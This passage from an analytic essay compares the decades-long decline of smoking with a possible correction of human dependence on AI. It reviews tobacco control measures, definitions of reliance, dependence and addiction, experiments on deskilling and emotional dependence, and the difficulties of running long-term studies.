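of its former level, a drop of about 9 percent. Roughly half of such a drop comes from people who quit or never start, and the other half from people who smoke less. A smoking rate of 20 percent would therefore fall to about 19 percent. The American Cancer Society's *Advances in Tobacco Control* notes that young people and those on low incomes respond more strongly than others.

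Price increases alone could not have produced the decline in smoking. At the same elasticity, halving consumption would require the price to rise by a factor of 2^(1 ÷ 0.4), or about 5.7, from $8 a pack to $45. Many smokers would be buying smuggled cigarettes long before the price got that high.

Smoke-free workplaces had a comparable or larger effect on the people they covered. A common estimate is that a complete ban lowers the share of employees who smoke by about four percentage points and leads those who still smoke to cut back by about three cigarettes a day. Bans also made smoking less visible and less normal, effects that these estimates do not measure.

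Help with quitting makes each attempt more likely to succeed. In one British randomized trial described by Jha, smokers given e-cigarettes were about twice as likely to have stopped after a year as those given nicotine patches. But most former smokers quit without nicotine replacement, so this help probably explains only a modest part of the national decline. The "Tips from Former Smokers" advertisements led an estimated one million or more people to quit, equal to about 3 percent of the 34 million Americans who smoked in 2017. That is a good result for an advertising campaign, but small compared with the whole decline.

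Blizzard suggests that limits on marketing and on where people could smoke achieved more than education did. The steady decline in Gallup's figures did begin just after cigarette advertising left television and radio in 1971, but anti-smoking sentiment was growing at the same time, and the timing alone cannot separate their effects. Cummings and Proctor list higher taxes, smoking restrictions, media campaigns and concern about second-hand smoke among the forces that made smoking less acceptable. No single measure on the list was enough to halve smoking, and the decline was slow partly because governments adopted the measures one at a time over decades.

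### Whether it had to take fifty years

A widely used model of the smoking epidemic divides it into four stages of 25 years each. *Modernisation, smoking and chronic disease* points out that this hundred-year span comes from the histories of a few Western countries, chiefly the United States and Britain. The tobacco industry in those countries fought the correction throughout, so the model cannot show how long a correction would take without industry opposition.

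The 36-year difference between the British doctors (18 years) and Americans (54 years) is a reasonable upper limit on the time that better information, stronger motives and less interference could have saved. The industry did not cause the whole difference, since the doctors had advantages that most smokers lacked. But companies chose to make the 1953 agreement, conceal funding and delay the assessment, and each of these lengthened the correction. It therefore did not have to take fifty years, and something nearer twenty looks possible for a popular and addictive product when its users accept the evidence.

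The AI industry could deliberately delay a correction, as the tobacco industry did. The companies that develop and finance AI are larger than the tobacco companies were in 1954, and governments use their products and want them to succeed. Competition among AI companies may not prevent a united front, since tobacco companies also competed and still maintained one for four decades.

The tobacco industry's campaign of doubt would probably be harder to repeat, because researchers, journalists and courts now know the tactics and AI developers have published some research on the harms of their own products. A harder problem is that people who doubt the harms of AI dependence may often be sincere. In 1953 the tobacco companies had evidence of carcinogens in their own files. Unless similar evidence of lost skills emerges from an AI company's files, outsiders will struggle to tell a campaign of doubt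 from a real scientific disagreement, and that uncertainty could slow a correction even if nobody is lying.

The table divides the history into consecutive stages. The last four add up to the 54 years of the correction.

| Stage | Dates for smoking | Years | Natural or manufactured | Would AI dependence share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the habit to first strong evidence | about 1910–1950 | about 40 | Natural | In part; probably shorter for adults' skills |
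| First strong evidence to confirmation | 1950–1954 | 4 | Natural | Yes |
| Confirmation to official acceptance | 1954–1964 | 10 | Mixed | Probably |
| Official acceptance to steady decline | 1964–1972 | 8 | Mixed | Probably, given similar political protection |
| Steady decline to half the 1965 smoking rate | 1972–2004 | 32 | Mixed | Uncertain; less craving, but generational turnover works against it |

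## How dependence on AI resembles smoking and where it differs

How much of tobacco control's delay would recur with AI depends on what kind of problem AI dependence is. Smoking was a habit, an addiction and a cause of disease, so campaigners could attack all three by persuading people to quit. With AI, the three can occur separately. For example, a person can use a chatbot all day without depending on it, and an office can depend on AI even if nobody there enjoys using it.

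### Use, reliance, dependence and addiction

A translator who opens an AI system forty times a day is a *frequent user*. She *relies* on the system if she sends clients its wording where she would once have chosen her own. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows earlier research in treating reliance as a behavior and trust as an attitude, so she might distrust the system and still rely on it when a deadline is close. Her reliance is appropriate if she keeps the good sentences and catches the bad ones. She is *dependent* if she could no longer produce an acceptable translation in a reasonable time without the system.

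*Addiction* requires more than this. Chalkidis and Søgaard use the psychiatrist Aviel Goodman's 1990 definition, under which behavior that can give pleasure and relieve inner discomfort is an addiction if it involves "recurrent failure to control the behavior" and the person continues it despite significant harm. The translator would meet both conditions if she had tried several times to stop talking to a chatbot at night and kept going while her sleep and her marriage suffered. Someone who has never tried to cut down, and has no reason to, does not meet them, however many hours she spends with a chatbot.

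The psychiatrist Octavian Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, arranges the clinical terms as a pyramid, with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top. This suits a clinic, where a patient may move from one level to the next, but it fits lost skill less well, because the translator could lose her ability to translate without coming close to addiction.

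Researchers often mix up dependence and addiction. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that some treated the terms as synonyms while others contrasted them. The questionnaires have the same problem. One counted agreement with "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" as a sign of dependence, although a capable and satisfied user might agree too. Another study took seven of its questions from a fast-food addiction scale. Milton and colleagues mention a "Generative AI Dependency Scale" that draws on Goodman's work on addiction, so a high score may indicate something closer to addiction than dependence.

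How researchers ask about AI dependence can change the answers they get. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model*, more than half of the 119 software professionals answered "often" or "very often" to most of the addiction questions, including one about feeling restless without AI. But when they described a working day without it, only a few mentioned any emotion, mostly tedium.

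### Whether AI addiction is a diagnosis

AI addiction is not a recognized diagnosis in 2026. The two main psychiatric manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, include gambling disorder but no disorder of chatbot use. They still differ on video games, which are decades older than ChatGPT. According to Vasiliu, ICD-11 recognizes gaming disorder, while DSM-5-TR lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more research.

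Even alarmed observers are not asking for a formal diagnosis yet. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025) compares AI companies to drug cartels but calls it far too early to add chatbot disorders to diagnostic manuals. According to EMJ's *Experts Urge Global Recognition of AI as Public Mental Health Concern*, the World Health Organization recommended in 2026 that governments recognize generative AI use as a public mental health concern and monitor emotional dependence. The recommendation does not define an illness.

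Without agreed criteria for AI dependence, nobody can say how common it is. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which the share with AI dependence rose from 17 to 24 percent over one semester, and a survey of 248 students in Zimbabwe in which 33 percent showed addictive patterns. The two studies used different questionnaires, so their figures can't be compared with each other, let alone with lung cancer counts.

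A diagnosis would help health services count and treat people who cannot control their use of AI. It would do little about lost skills, because being unable to write a legal brief is not an illness, and health services cannot diagnose or treat a law firm whose staff have lost that skill.

### Five hard cases

An adult who splits restaurant bills with a calculator relies on it but is not dependent, since she learned arithmetic at school and could do the sum on paper. An accountant with four thousand entries to add up is dependent, because adding them by hand would take days. Neither has lost much, because calculators are cheap, many companies make them, and they all give the same correct answer, so the accountant is unlikely ever to have to manage without one. Dependence becomes harmful when the tool might fail or be withdrawn, when its output needs checking, or when the lost ability was worth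 having for its own sake.

The case of a pilot who rarely flies by hand is more worrying. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research showing that cockpit automation leaves manual skills largely intact but weakens pilots' awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Such a pilot can probably still land the plane on a clear day, but she may have lost the ability to work out what has gone wrong when the automation fails. She could be dependent for years without anyone noticing, and her passengers share the risk.

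A programmer who can no longer debug code unaided is dependent by definition. He can also no longer check what the AI writes, so he is more likely to accept its mistakes. His employer is not dependent as long as a colleague can still do the work. This degree of dependence may be less common than heavy use suggests. Of the 119 software professionals asked to imagine a day without AI, 45 said they would be slower, less efficient or have to work harder, and 35 expected little or no effect. One of the 35 would go back to Google and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, but another expected little effect only because he would wait for the AI to come back. People may also overestimate how much they remember when they only imagine working without AI.

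Addiction is a serious question for lonely people with chatbot companions. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), which draws on discussions in 14 Reddit forums, lists attachment to such companions as one type of chatbot addiction, alongside escapist role-play and endless chains of questions. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on one idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the five with two sisterly characters and to drop romantic themes, and he improved over the next ten days. He was harmed, but a man who can change his behavior that quickly does not clearly meet Goodman's first condition.

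Someone who talks to a companion chatbot instead of seeing friends may lose those friends, but someone who would otherwise be alone may lose nothing and gain some comfort. In an April 2026 American Psychological Association survey, reported by the medical information service epocrates, 68 percent of psychologists whose patients used chatbots socially or for mental health said these patients felt supported or validated, and 36 percent reported patients developing dependency. Only about 6 percent of the psychologists invited took part, and their patients are people already seeking help. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* cites a study in which five weeks of social and emotional AI use increased attachment but not dependence. Five weeks is a short time, but the result is a reason not to treat fondness for a chatbot as a symptom of dependence.

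A tax office that has replaced its caseworkers with AI depends on it, even though no individual does. The former caseworkers can still assess a return, and some may now do so for accounting firms, so society keeps the skill for a while after the office has lost it. Taxpayers may lose the chance to have a person reconsider a decision. A questionnaire about craving or restlessness would not detect any of this, because there is no individual user to fill it in.

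Addiction is at most a minor issue in four of the five cases. Most of what helped smokers quit, such as nicotine patches and telephone counseling, would be useless to the pilot or the tax office.

### What AI dependence shares with smoking

People choose and enjoy both cigarettes and chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which around half of American adults and 64 percent of teenagers used chatbots. Much of this use is voluntary. By mid-2025, according to a study cited by Chalkidis and Søgaard, about 70 percent of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work. Psychiatric Times reports that many users were furious when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT with features meant to reduce dependence, and interprets their anger as withdrawal. They could equally have been annoyed that a product they liked had changed.

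The harm also builds up gradually and appears late. One cigarette does no measurable damage, and neither does one delegated email. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe deskilling as a gradual, partial loss of abilities that people no longer practice. They note that a reviewer can spot a violent or illegal reply by reading it, but the effect on a user's abilities shows up only across many conversations. This helps explain why AI developers' safety work has focused on harmful replies. In 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard found no papers on deskilling among about 18,000 at the leading technical AI conferences.

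Finally, sellers profit from use. *Limbic Capitalism Has Been Driving Addiction for Hundreds of Years*, by the historian David Courtwright with Haidt and Rausch, applies Courtwright's term "limbic capitalism" to industries that make money by encouraging excessive consumption of things the brain finds rewarding. His clearest example is the computerized slot machine, where 10 percent of gamblers supplied 80 to 90 percent of the revenue. Haidt and Rausch expect AI to strengthen the pattern, because AI companies must earn enormous sums to repay their investors. Psychiatric Times likens free chatbots to a drug dealer's free samples.

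The comparison with slot machines is a weak one. A cigarette company earned more from every extra pack, but a chatbot company bears a computing cost for every reply, and a subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee brings in no more by chatting all night. Free plans stop responding for several hours once a user reaches a limit, whereas tobacco companies never capped how much their customers smoked. An AI company that sells subscriptions gains more from being indispensable than from being used constantly. That incentive leads toward dependence rather than addiction, and a rule limiting screen time would not address it. Companies that carry advertising or charge business customers by usage have an incentive closer to the tobacco industry's.

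### Where the comparison fails

AI brings large benefits, which makes a correction harder. Cigarettes gave pleasure and relieved the craving they had created, so public health officials could treat every cigarette not smoked as a gain. A tax that cut AI use by 9 percent, as a higher cigarette price might cut smoking, would also cut a good deal of useful translation, tutoring and medical advice. Courtwright likens internet addicts to food addicts, who have to keep eating, whereas drug addicts can try to quit completely. Therapists treating internet addicts aim for abstinence only from the problematic applications and for balance in everything else. A society that wants less AI dependence also has to decide which uses to discourage, and agreeing on that will take longer than agreeing that people shouldn't smoke.

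The harm from AI dependence is often a lost ability, not a disease like those smoking causes. A correction would therefore be harder to start, because people don't feel ill when they forget how to structure an argument, but perhaps easier to finish, because a lost skill can come back. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* summarizes earlier research as showing that dependence on a technology is usually reversible if people deliberately change their behavior. Quitting smoking does not usually reverse lung cancer. Recovery is most plausible for adults who once had the skill and can practice it again, while people who never learned it must start from the beginning.

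Researchers on AI dependence have no agreed outcome to measure, which makes correction harder and brings no offsetting advantage. Doll and Hill could count deaths, and even tobacco companies could not dispute that the deaths had occurred. Researchers on AI dependence use scales that often measure different things under the same name. Dagnino and colleagues found that almost all of the 37 studies they reviewed relied on surveys, most of which questioned people only once, so the studies could seldom show whether heavy AI use causes loneliness or lonely people use more AI. This evidence is already so uncertain that a company would not need to manufacture doubt about it. The best substitute for counting deaths is probably to test how well people do a specific task without AI.

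Competition also pushes people who would rather not use AI to adopt it, which makes dependence harder to correct. Nonsmokers didn't face this pressure, since they didn't lose contracts because their rivals smoked. Campaigners for indoor smoking bans could also draw on a stable majority of nonsmokers. If half of adults already use chatbots and employers push the rest toward AI, campaigners against AI dependence cannot count on a similar majority.

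AI products change faster than cigarettes did. Manufacturers introduced filters and "light" brands, but cigarettes changed slowly enough that the British Doctors Study could follow smokers for fifty years and still produce useful findings about smoking. Chalkidis and Søgaard caution that findings about a particular AI system, such as the 2022 version of ChatGPT, are hard to extend to later ones. A company can therefore truthfully respond to almost any long study by saying that it no longer sells the product studied.

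But a company that can change its product for every user at once can also repair it that quickly. When the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, it did not have to persuade users one by one to give up the habit. Tobacco regulators had no comparable power over smoking. A sudden repair can itself do harm, though, as Vasiliu reports that Replika users reacted with grief, anger and distress. Rapid change makes evidence slower to gather, but it also allows a faster remedy if someone can make the company deliver it.

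### Whether this is another panic

All of this assumes there is something to correct. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, doubt this, at least for addiction. They argue that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, especially when people adopt them quickly. At least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction" existed by early 2025, all modeled on criteria for drug and alcohol disorders. Such scales measure heavy use on the assumption that it resembles drug use. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues find no robust evidence of the impaired control, distress and damage to daily life that would justify the word addiction, and they warn against unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

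People who object to the comparison with smoking are right about addiction for most users. Their argument does not settle whether people lose skills, but the history of calculators supports a similar objection on that point. Hembree and Dessart combined 79 classroom studies of calculators in 1986, and Ellington combined 54 in 2003. According to Margondai and colleagues, these meta-analyses found that calculators improved students' problem-solving and their ability to carry out mathematical operations. A prediction that calculators would ruin children's mathematics would have been wrong, judged by the same kind of evidence that critics of AI now ask for.

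Other old fears about technology have also found little support. Plato thought writing would weaken memory, but few people now think literacy has made anyone less intelligent. A well-known 2011 finding that people remember less when they expect to be able to look things up has partly failed to replicate. An analysis of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults found a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment among those who used technology. This is a correlation, and people whose minds are failing may stop using computers, but it does not support the idea that screens cause dementia. Dagnino and colleagues argue that much of what researchers label AI dependence may be sensible delegation, and that use becomes a problem only when it causes real impairment, loss of control or distress.

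A test that requires distress or visible impairment works well for addiction but badly for lost skills. A pilot who has lost the skill of flying manually feels no distress and flies perfectly well until the automation fails. A tax office that has lost its expertise may also run smoothly for years. By the time the impairment is visible, detecting it is too late to be of much use.

There are also reasons to think AI differs from a calculator. Margondai and colleagues point out that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI also does the composing. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, but a chatbot can make that decision, explain the answer and write the report. It can also take over an exercise plan, a contract and a dispute with a landlord, so a person who hands over all of these may have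 nowhere left to practice judgment. Calculators are also almost never wrong, while AI systems sometimes are, and people who depend on them may lose the ability to notice the errors. This last difference will shrink as AI becomes more accurate.

Margondai and colleagues themselves call the idea that generative AI breaks the pattern a hypothesis with early and limited support. The calculator studies deserve more weight than this hypothesis where conditions are similar. But those studies took place in classrooms, where a teacher taught mathematics and could decide when students used calculators. An office worker with a chatbot usually has no one to teach her or check what she can do without it.

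If calculators proved harmless because schools taught students arithmetic first, much AI dependence may need only a modest correction. People would learn a skill before delegating it to AI, and adults could otherwise use AI as they like. That would be a far smaller task than persuading tens of millions of smokers to quit, but it requires enough people who still have the skill to teach it.

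## How quickly harm from AI dependence can be shown

Researchers can test AI much as the calculator studies tested what students could do. They let some people practice with a chatbot, take it away, and compare them with people who never had one. Cigarettes had been spreading for about forty years before the studies of 1950. But by July 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, researchers had published an experiment on chatbots with nearly a thousand students.

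Experiments on AI use can be quick because a failure to learn shows up within an hour, while lung cancer takes decades to develop. But such a quick result may not be evidence of lasting dependence.

### Experiments that take the AI away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in high school mathematics. It took place at a large Turkish school in the fall of 2023, in about fifty classrooms over four ninety-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practiced with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version instructed to protect learning, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48 percent and the tutoring version by 127 percent. When the AI was taken away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot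 earned grades 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI. The tutoring version largely avoided this loss.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while the other group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

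That gap is probably exaggerated. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant in the AI group could pass by asking the AI for answers. In all, the exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions to begin with than the remaining AI users.

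The second trial screened everyone with an easy pretest before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent, which was still statistically significant. The AI group skipped 10 percent of the problems and the controls 7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third trial used reading comprehension questions. The gap was wider, at 76 percent against 89 percent, and the AI group skipped significantly more questions than the controls.

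Six percentage points is a noticeable effect for a session of about 15 minutes, but it is not clear evidence of deskilling. The controls had just worked through 11 fraction problems on their own, while many in the AI group had copied answers, so part of the gap may be a warm-up effect. Participants also received the same pay whether or not they answered correctly, so they had less reason to keep trying than they would in an exam or at work. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting quick answers changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder and they turn to AI more. If so, the effect would grow with use, but the trials were too short to test that. Liu and colleagues also present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but a few minutes of fractions and reading is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

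In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied work closer to people's jobs. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library they didn't know. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 17 percent lower. On average, the AI group also hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster.

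These programmers were new to Trio but not to programming, and more than half had at least seven years' experience. Experience evidently did not protect them from failing to learn the library, although that is a much smaller loss than failing to learn to program. Shen and Tamkin had also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which encourages copying.

Tamkin works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Shen did the research through the company's fellowship program. Anthropic published its own summary of the research, including the lower scores. The tobacco companies acted very differently in 1954, but one open publication is not enough to tell how a company would treat a finding that threatened its revenue.

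### Asking for answers and asking for help

Access to AI does not seem harmful by itself. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested 704 British adults on fractions in August 2026, using an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only on request. On the final unaided test, participants who had practiced with this assistant solved 62 percent of the problems, and those who had practiced without AI solved 65 percent. The difference was well within what chance could produce.

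This result is more compatible with the findings of Liu and colleagues than it seems. Maier and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but the better-controlled fraction trial had found only 0.2. A study with groups of about 140 people would miss an effect that small about half the time. Participants also used the AI differently. Fewer than 40 percent of those with the plain assistant ever requested a complete answer, whereas 61 percent of the AI group in the second trial by Liu and colleagues used it mainly for answers.

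Maier and colleagues also tested prompting people to reflect. After each problem, some participants saw a short note about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding. The note did not tell them to ask for less help, but it roughly halved the odds that they would request a complete answer. People who received only this intervention solved 67 percent of the final problems, about the same as people who had practiced without AI. The evidence for better scores is fairly weak, since the 95 percent confidence interval just includes no effect. Another intervention, which gave fewer points for answers obtained with more help, did not improve scores.

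The second trial by Liu and colleagues gives only limited evidence that hints are safer than answers, because participants chose how to use the AI. People who said they had used it for hints or clarification later solved 76 percent of the problems, compared with 65 percent for those who said they had used it for answers and 77 percent for the controls. But the 12 percent who said they had not used it at all solved 89 percent, although they had done much the same thing as the controls. They were probably more able or more motivated, even though the pretest had not detected it, and the same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

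Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern in their screen recordings. Programmers who asked for explanations, asked only conceptual questions, or generated code and then worked to understand it averaged 65 to 86 percent on the quiz, depending on the approach. Those who handed over the coding or debugging averaged 24 to 39 percent. Only 26 people had the assistant, so just a few used each of the six approaches, and they had again chosen their approach themselves.

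Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, avoided part of this problem by randomly varying how many points people had to spend for help. Their 124 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order. One group could spend points to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object, a second could do the same for more points, and a third was offered no help. After the help was removed, the three groups were about equally accurate, but the first group took 112 seconds per puzzle and the third took 92. Improvement was associated with how long people worked alone before asking for help, not with how often they asked.

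Some results are more favorable to AI. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), novice programmers wrote more correct code with an AI code generator and did no worse without it, even a week later. Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which generative AI made programmers more productive but had no significant effect on learning, and a study in which a carefully designed AI tutor outperformed active learning in class.

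The Turkish experiment remains the best evidence that chatbot design matters, because the students did not choose between the ordinary chatbot and the tutoring version. If much of the harm comes from asking for answers, changing how chatbots respond could prevent it faster than tobacco control changed smokers' habits. But users would have to accept the change, and Maier and colleagues cite research in which people got around such limits when an unrestricted chatbot was available.

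### Skills people already had

The experiments so far are mostly about learning. There is less evidence that experienced workers lose skills they already have, and the best of it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may become cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors at four Polish centers, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

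A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time. The mix of men and women does not explain the fall in detection, because the later group had more men, and doctors find adenomas more often in men. But Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. It is also unclear whether the later patients who had a procedure without AI were chosen at random.

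*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3 percent of procedures before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

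The Norwegian study is larger than the Polish one and also measured what happened after AI was removed, but it wasn't randomized either. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill, especially among the less experienced. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The two studies also counted different growths. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate but overlaps the range of uncertainty around that estimate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of doctors losing skill. One study that a larger one doesn't support isn't enough to establish that AI deskills experienced doctors.

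### Emotional dependence

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. They defined emotional dependence as distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, which is closer to addiction than to being unable to do a task without AI.

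People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month more emotionally dependent, lonelier and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and those whose month was going badly may have used the chatbot more because they were lonely. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the slight fall in average loneliness over the four weeks.

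The randomized comparisons are more reliable and less alarming. For a given amount of use, both voice modes led to less emotional dependence than text did, and personal conversations led to less than open-ended ones. These advantages faded among heavier users. The average participant talked for just over five minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, so we can learn little from the results about people who spend whole evenings with a companion chatbot.

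### What short studies leave out

Nobody has yet followed people through years of heavy AI use the way Doll and his colleagues followed doctors who smoked. The table shows how short the main studies were.

| Study | AI system | Time with AI | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | Four 90-minute class sessions | After access ended |
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o | Up to 35 minutes | Minutes later |
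| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5 | 10–15 minutes | Immediately |
| Maier and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 10 fraction problems | Almost immediately |
| Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed by Zhou | ENDO-AID | Up to 3 months | During the same 3 months |
| Pedersen and colleagues | GI Genius | 69–312 colonoscopies per doctor | After AI was removed |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4 weeks | None |

In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues review the research before building a mathematical model of long-term cognitive decline. They found mostly short-term and correlational evidence, and they call irreversible decline a hypothesis. One study they discuss followed 54 adults through three essay-writing sessions over four months. Those who wrote with AI were worse at recalling quotations immediately afterward and showed less connected brain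 activity while writing, but neither result establishes a permanent change. Surveys also associate heavy AI use with weaker critical thinking, but people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more.

Researchers also know very little about whether a lost skill comes back. To find out, they would have to measure a loss of skill, let people practice without AI, and test them again. The study of Norwegian doctors came closest, but the doctors had no measurable loss to recover from. The answer matters for lock-in because a hospital could probably still give up AI if its doctors needed two weeks of practice to regain a skill, but might not be able to if they needed years.

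AI developers replace their models faster than researchers can complete long studies. The Polish procedures took place between September 2021 and March 2022, but the paper appeared in August 2025. Chatbot experiments are faster. Maier and colleagues received ethical approval on July 31, 2026, ran their trial in August and released the results in September. But a study of five years' use would take longer, and its participants would have used many different models by the end.

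Some findings should still hold for newer models, because people who copy answers don't get the practice no matter which model provides them. Liu and colleagues supplied GPT-5 with the correct solutions, and the simulated assistant in the puzzle experiment was always right, so greater accuracy would have made no difference in either experiment. The finding that programmers saved no significant time with GPT-4o is much more likely to be out of date. None of these experiments examined people who give an AI agent an entire project and see only the finished product. They could get less practice than people who ask for answers one at a time.

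There is therefore strong causal evidence for one narrow harm. Students who practice with a chatbot that readily gives answers can learn less, and the period for correcting that harm arguably began in 2024. It has not clearly begun for experienced workers, since the two colonoscopy studies disagree. Fast experiments have produced evidence sooner only for harms that appear quickly.

### How little attention the subject gets

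Short experiments are also cheap. Liu and colleagues paid their participants $2.60 or $3.40 each, less than $4,000 in total. A study lasting years would cost far more and need researchers willing to spend much of their careers on the subject.

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for the main areas of AI safety. Of about 18,000 papers published in 2025, more than 2,000 were about AI safety, but only 10 were about threats to users' thinking or mental health. Two of those 10 were about addiction.

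The count somewhat overstates the neglect. A keyword search can miss papers that use other terms, and much of the relevant work appears outside these conferences, including the Turkish experiment, which was published in a general science journal. Several of the trials described here date from 2026, after the count ended. Even so, about one paper in 1,800 is a tiny share for the field whose members design the products.

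Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons. Companies have more legal reason to work on discrimination and illegal content, and reducing reliance on a product does not obviously make money. Academics have reason to choose problems they can publish on quickly, and many follow the industry's agenda because it has the computers and much of the talent. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that this list is based largely on their perception. Companies do sometimes investigate such harms. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in two of the main studies, and an AI company can provide data and access that outsiders lack. But public knowledge then depends partly on what the companies choose to study.

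### The shrinking comparison group

Long studies are also becoming harder to run, because researchers need people who don't use AI. They can easily ask someone to go without it for 15 minutes, but persuading a thousand students or accountants to avoid it for five years would be very difficult, and many would use it anyway.

Suppose that AI lowers people's unaided scores by 10 points, but half of the control group also uses it. The measured difference will be

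10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 points

A difference half as large takes four times as many participants to detect with the same confidence. If 80 percent of the controls use AI, the difference falls from 10 points to 2, and the study needs 25 times as many participants. Without them, it could easily miss a real harm.

Doll and Hill could link smoking to lung cancer with only 27 nonsmokers among their male controls because smoking multiplied the risk about fourteen times. A group of 27 would be too small to detect a six-point difference in test scores. The controls in an AI experiment may also have used AI for years. In the four-week study by Fang and colleagues, 47 percent of participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week.

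Researchers can compare people who trained before AI became common with those who trained later, but the two groups also differ in other ways. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses field data to make this comparison for an elite skill. It finds that the cohorts practiced differently, in a way consistent with AI assistance. Existing users adopting AI cannot explain the difference, but the paper acknowledges that this does not establish AI as the cause. For causal evidence, this study of real training relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which participants worked with an unfamiliar programming library for about half an hour.

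Test results from people who have not yet used AI much would remain useful for decades, but researchers cannot collect them later.

### Why evidence about institutions comes last

Lock-in matters most in firms, hospitals and government offices, because an individual who has lost a skill can often turn to a colleague. These organizations are also the hardest to study. A thousand employees of one company share the same managers, software and training, so they provide much less information than a thousand unrelated people.

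Statisticians measure this problem with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the number of people a study needs. For groups of equal size it is

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of people studied in each organization and *ρ* is a measure, from 0 to 1, of how similar colleagues are on the outcome. In an invented trial with 20 firms, 500 employees in each and a modest similarity of 0.05, the design effect is about 26. The 10,000 employees would provide about as much information as 385 unrelated people. Adding employees at the same firms would hardly help. The researchers would need more firms, and each would have to let chance decide whether it used AI.

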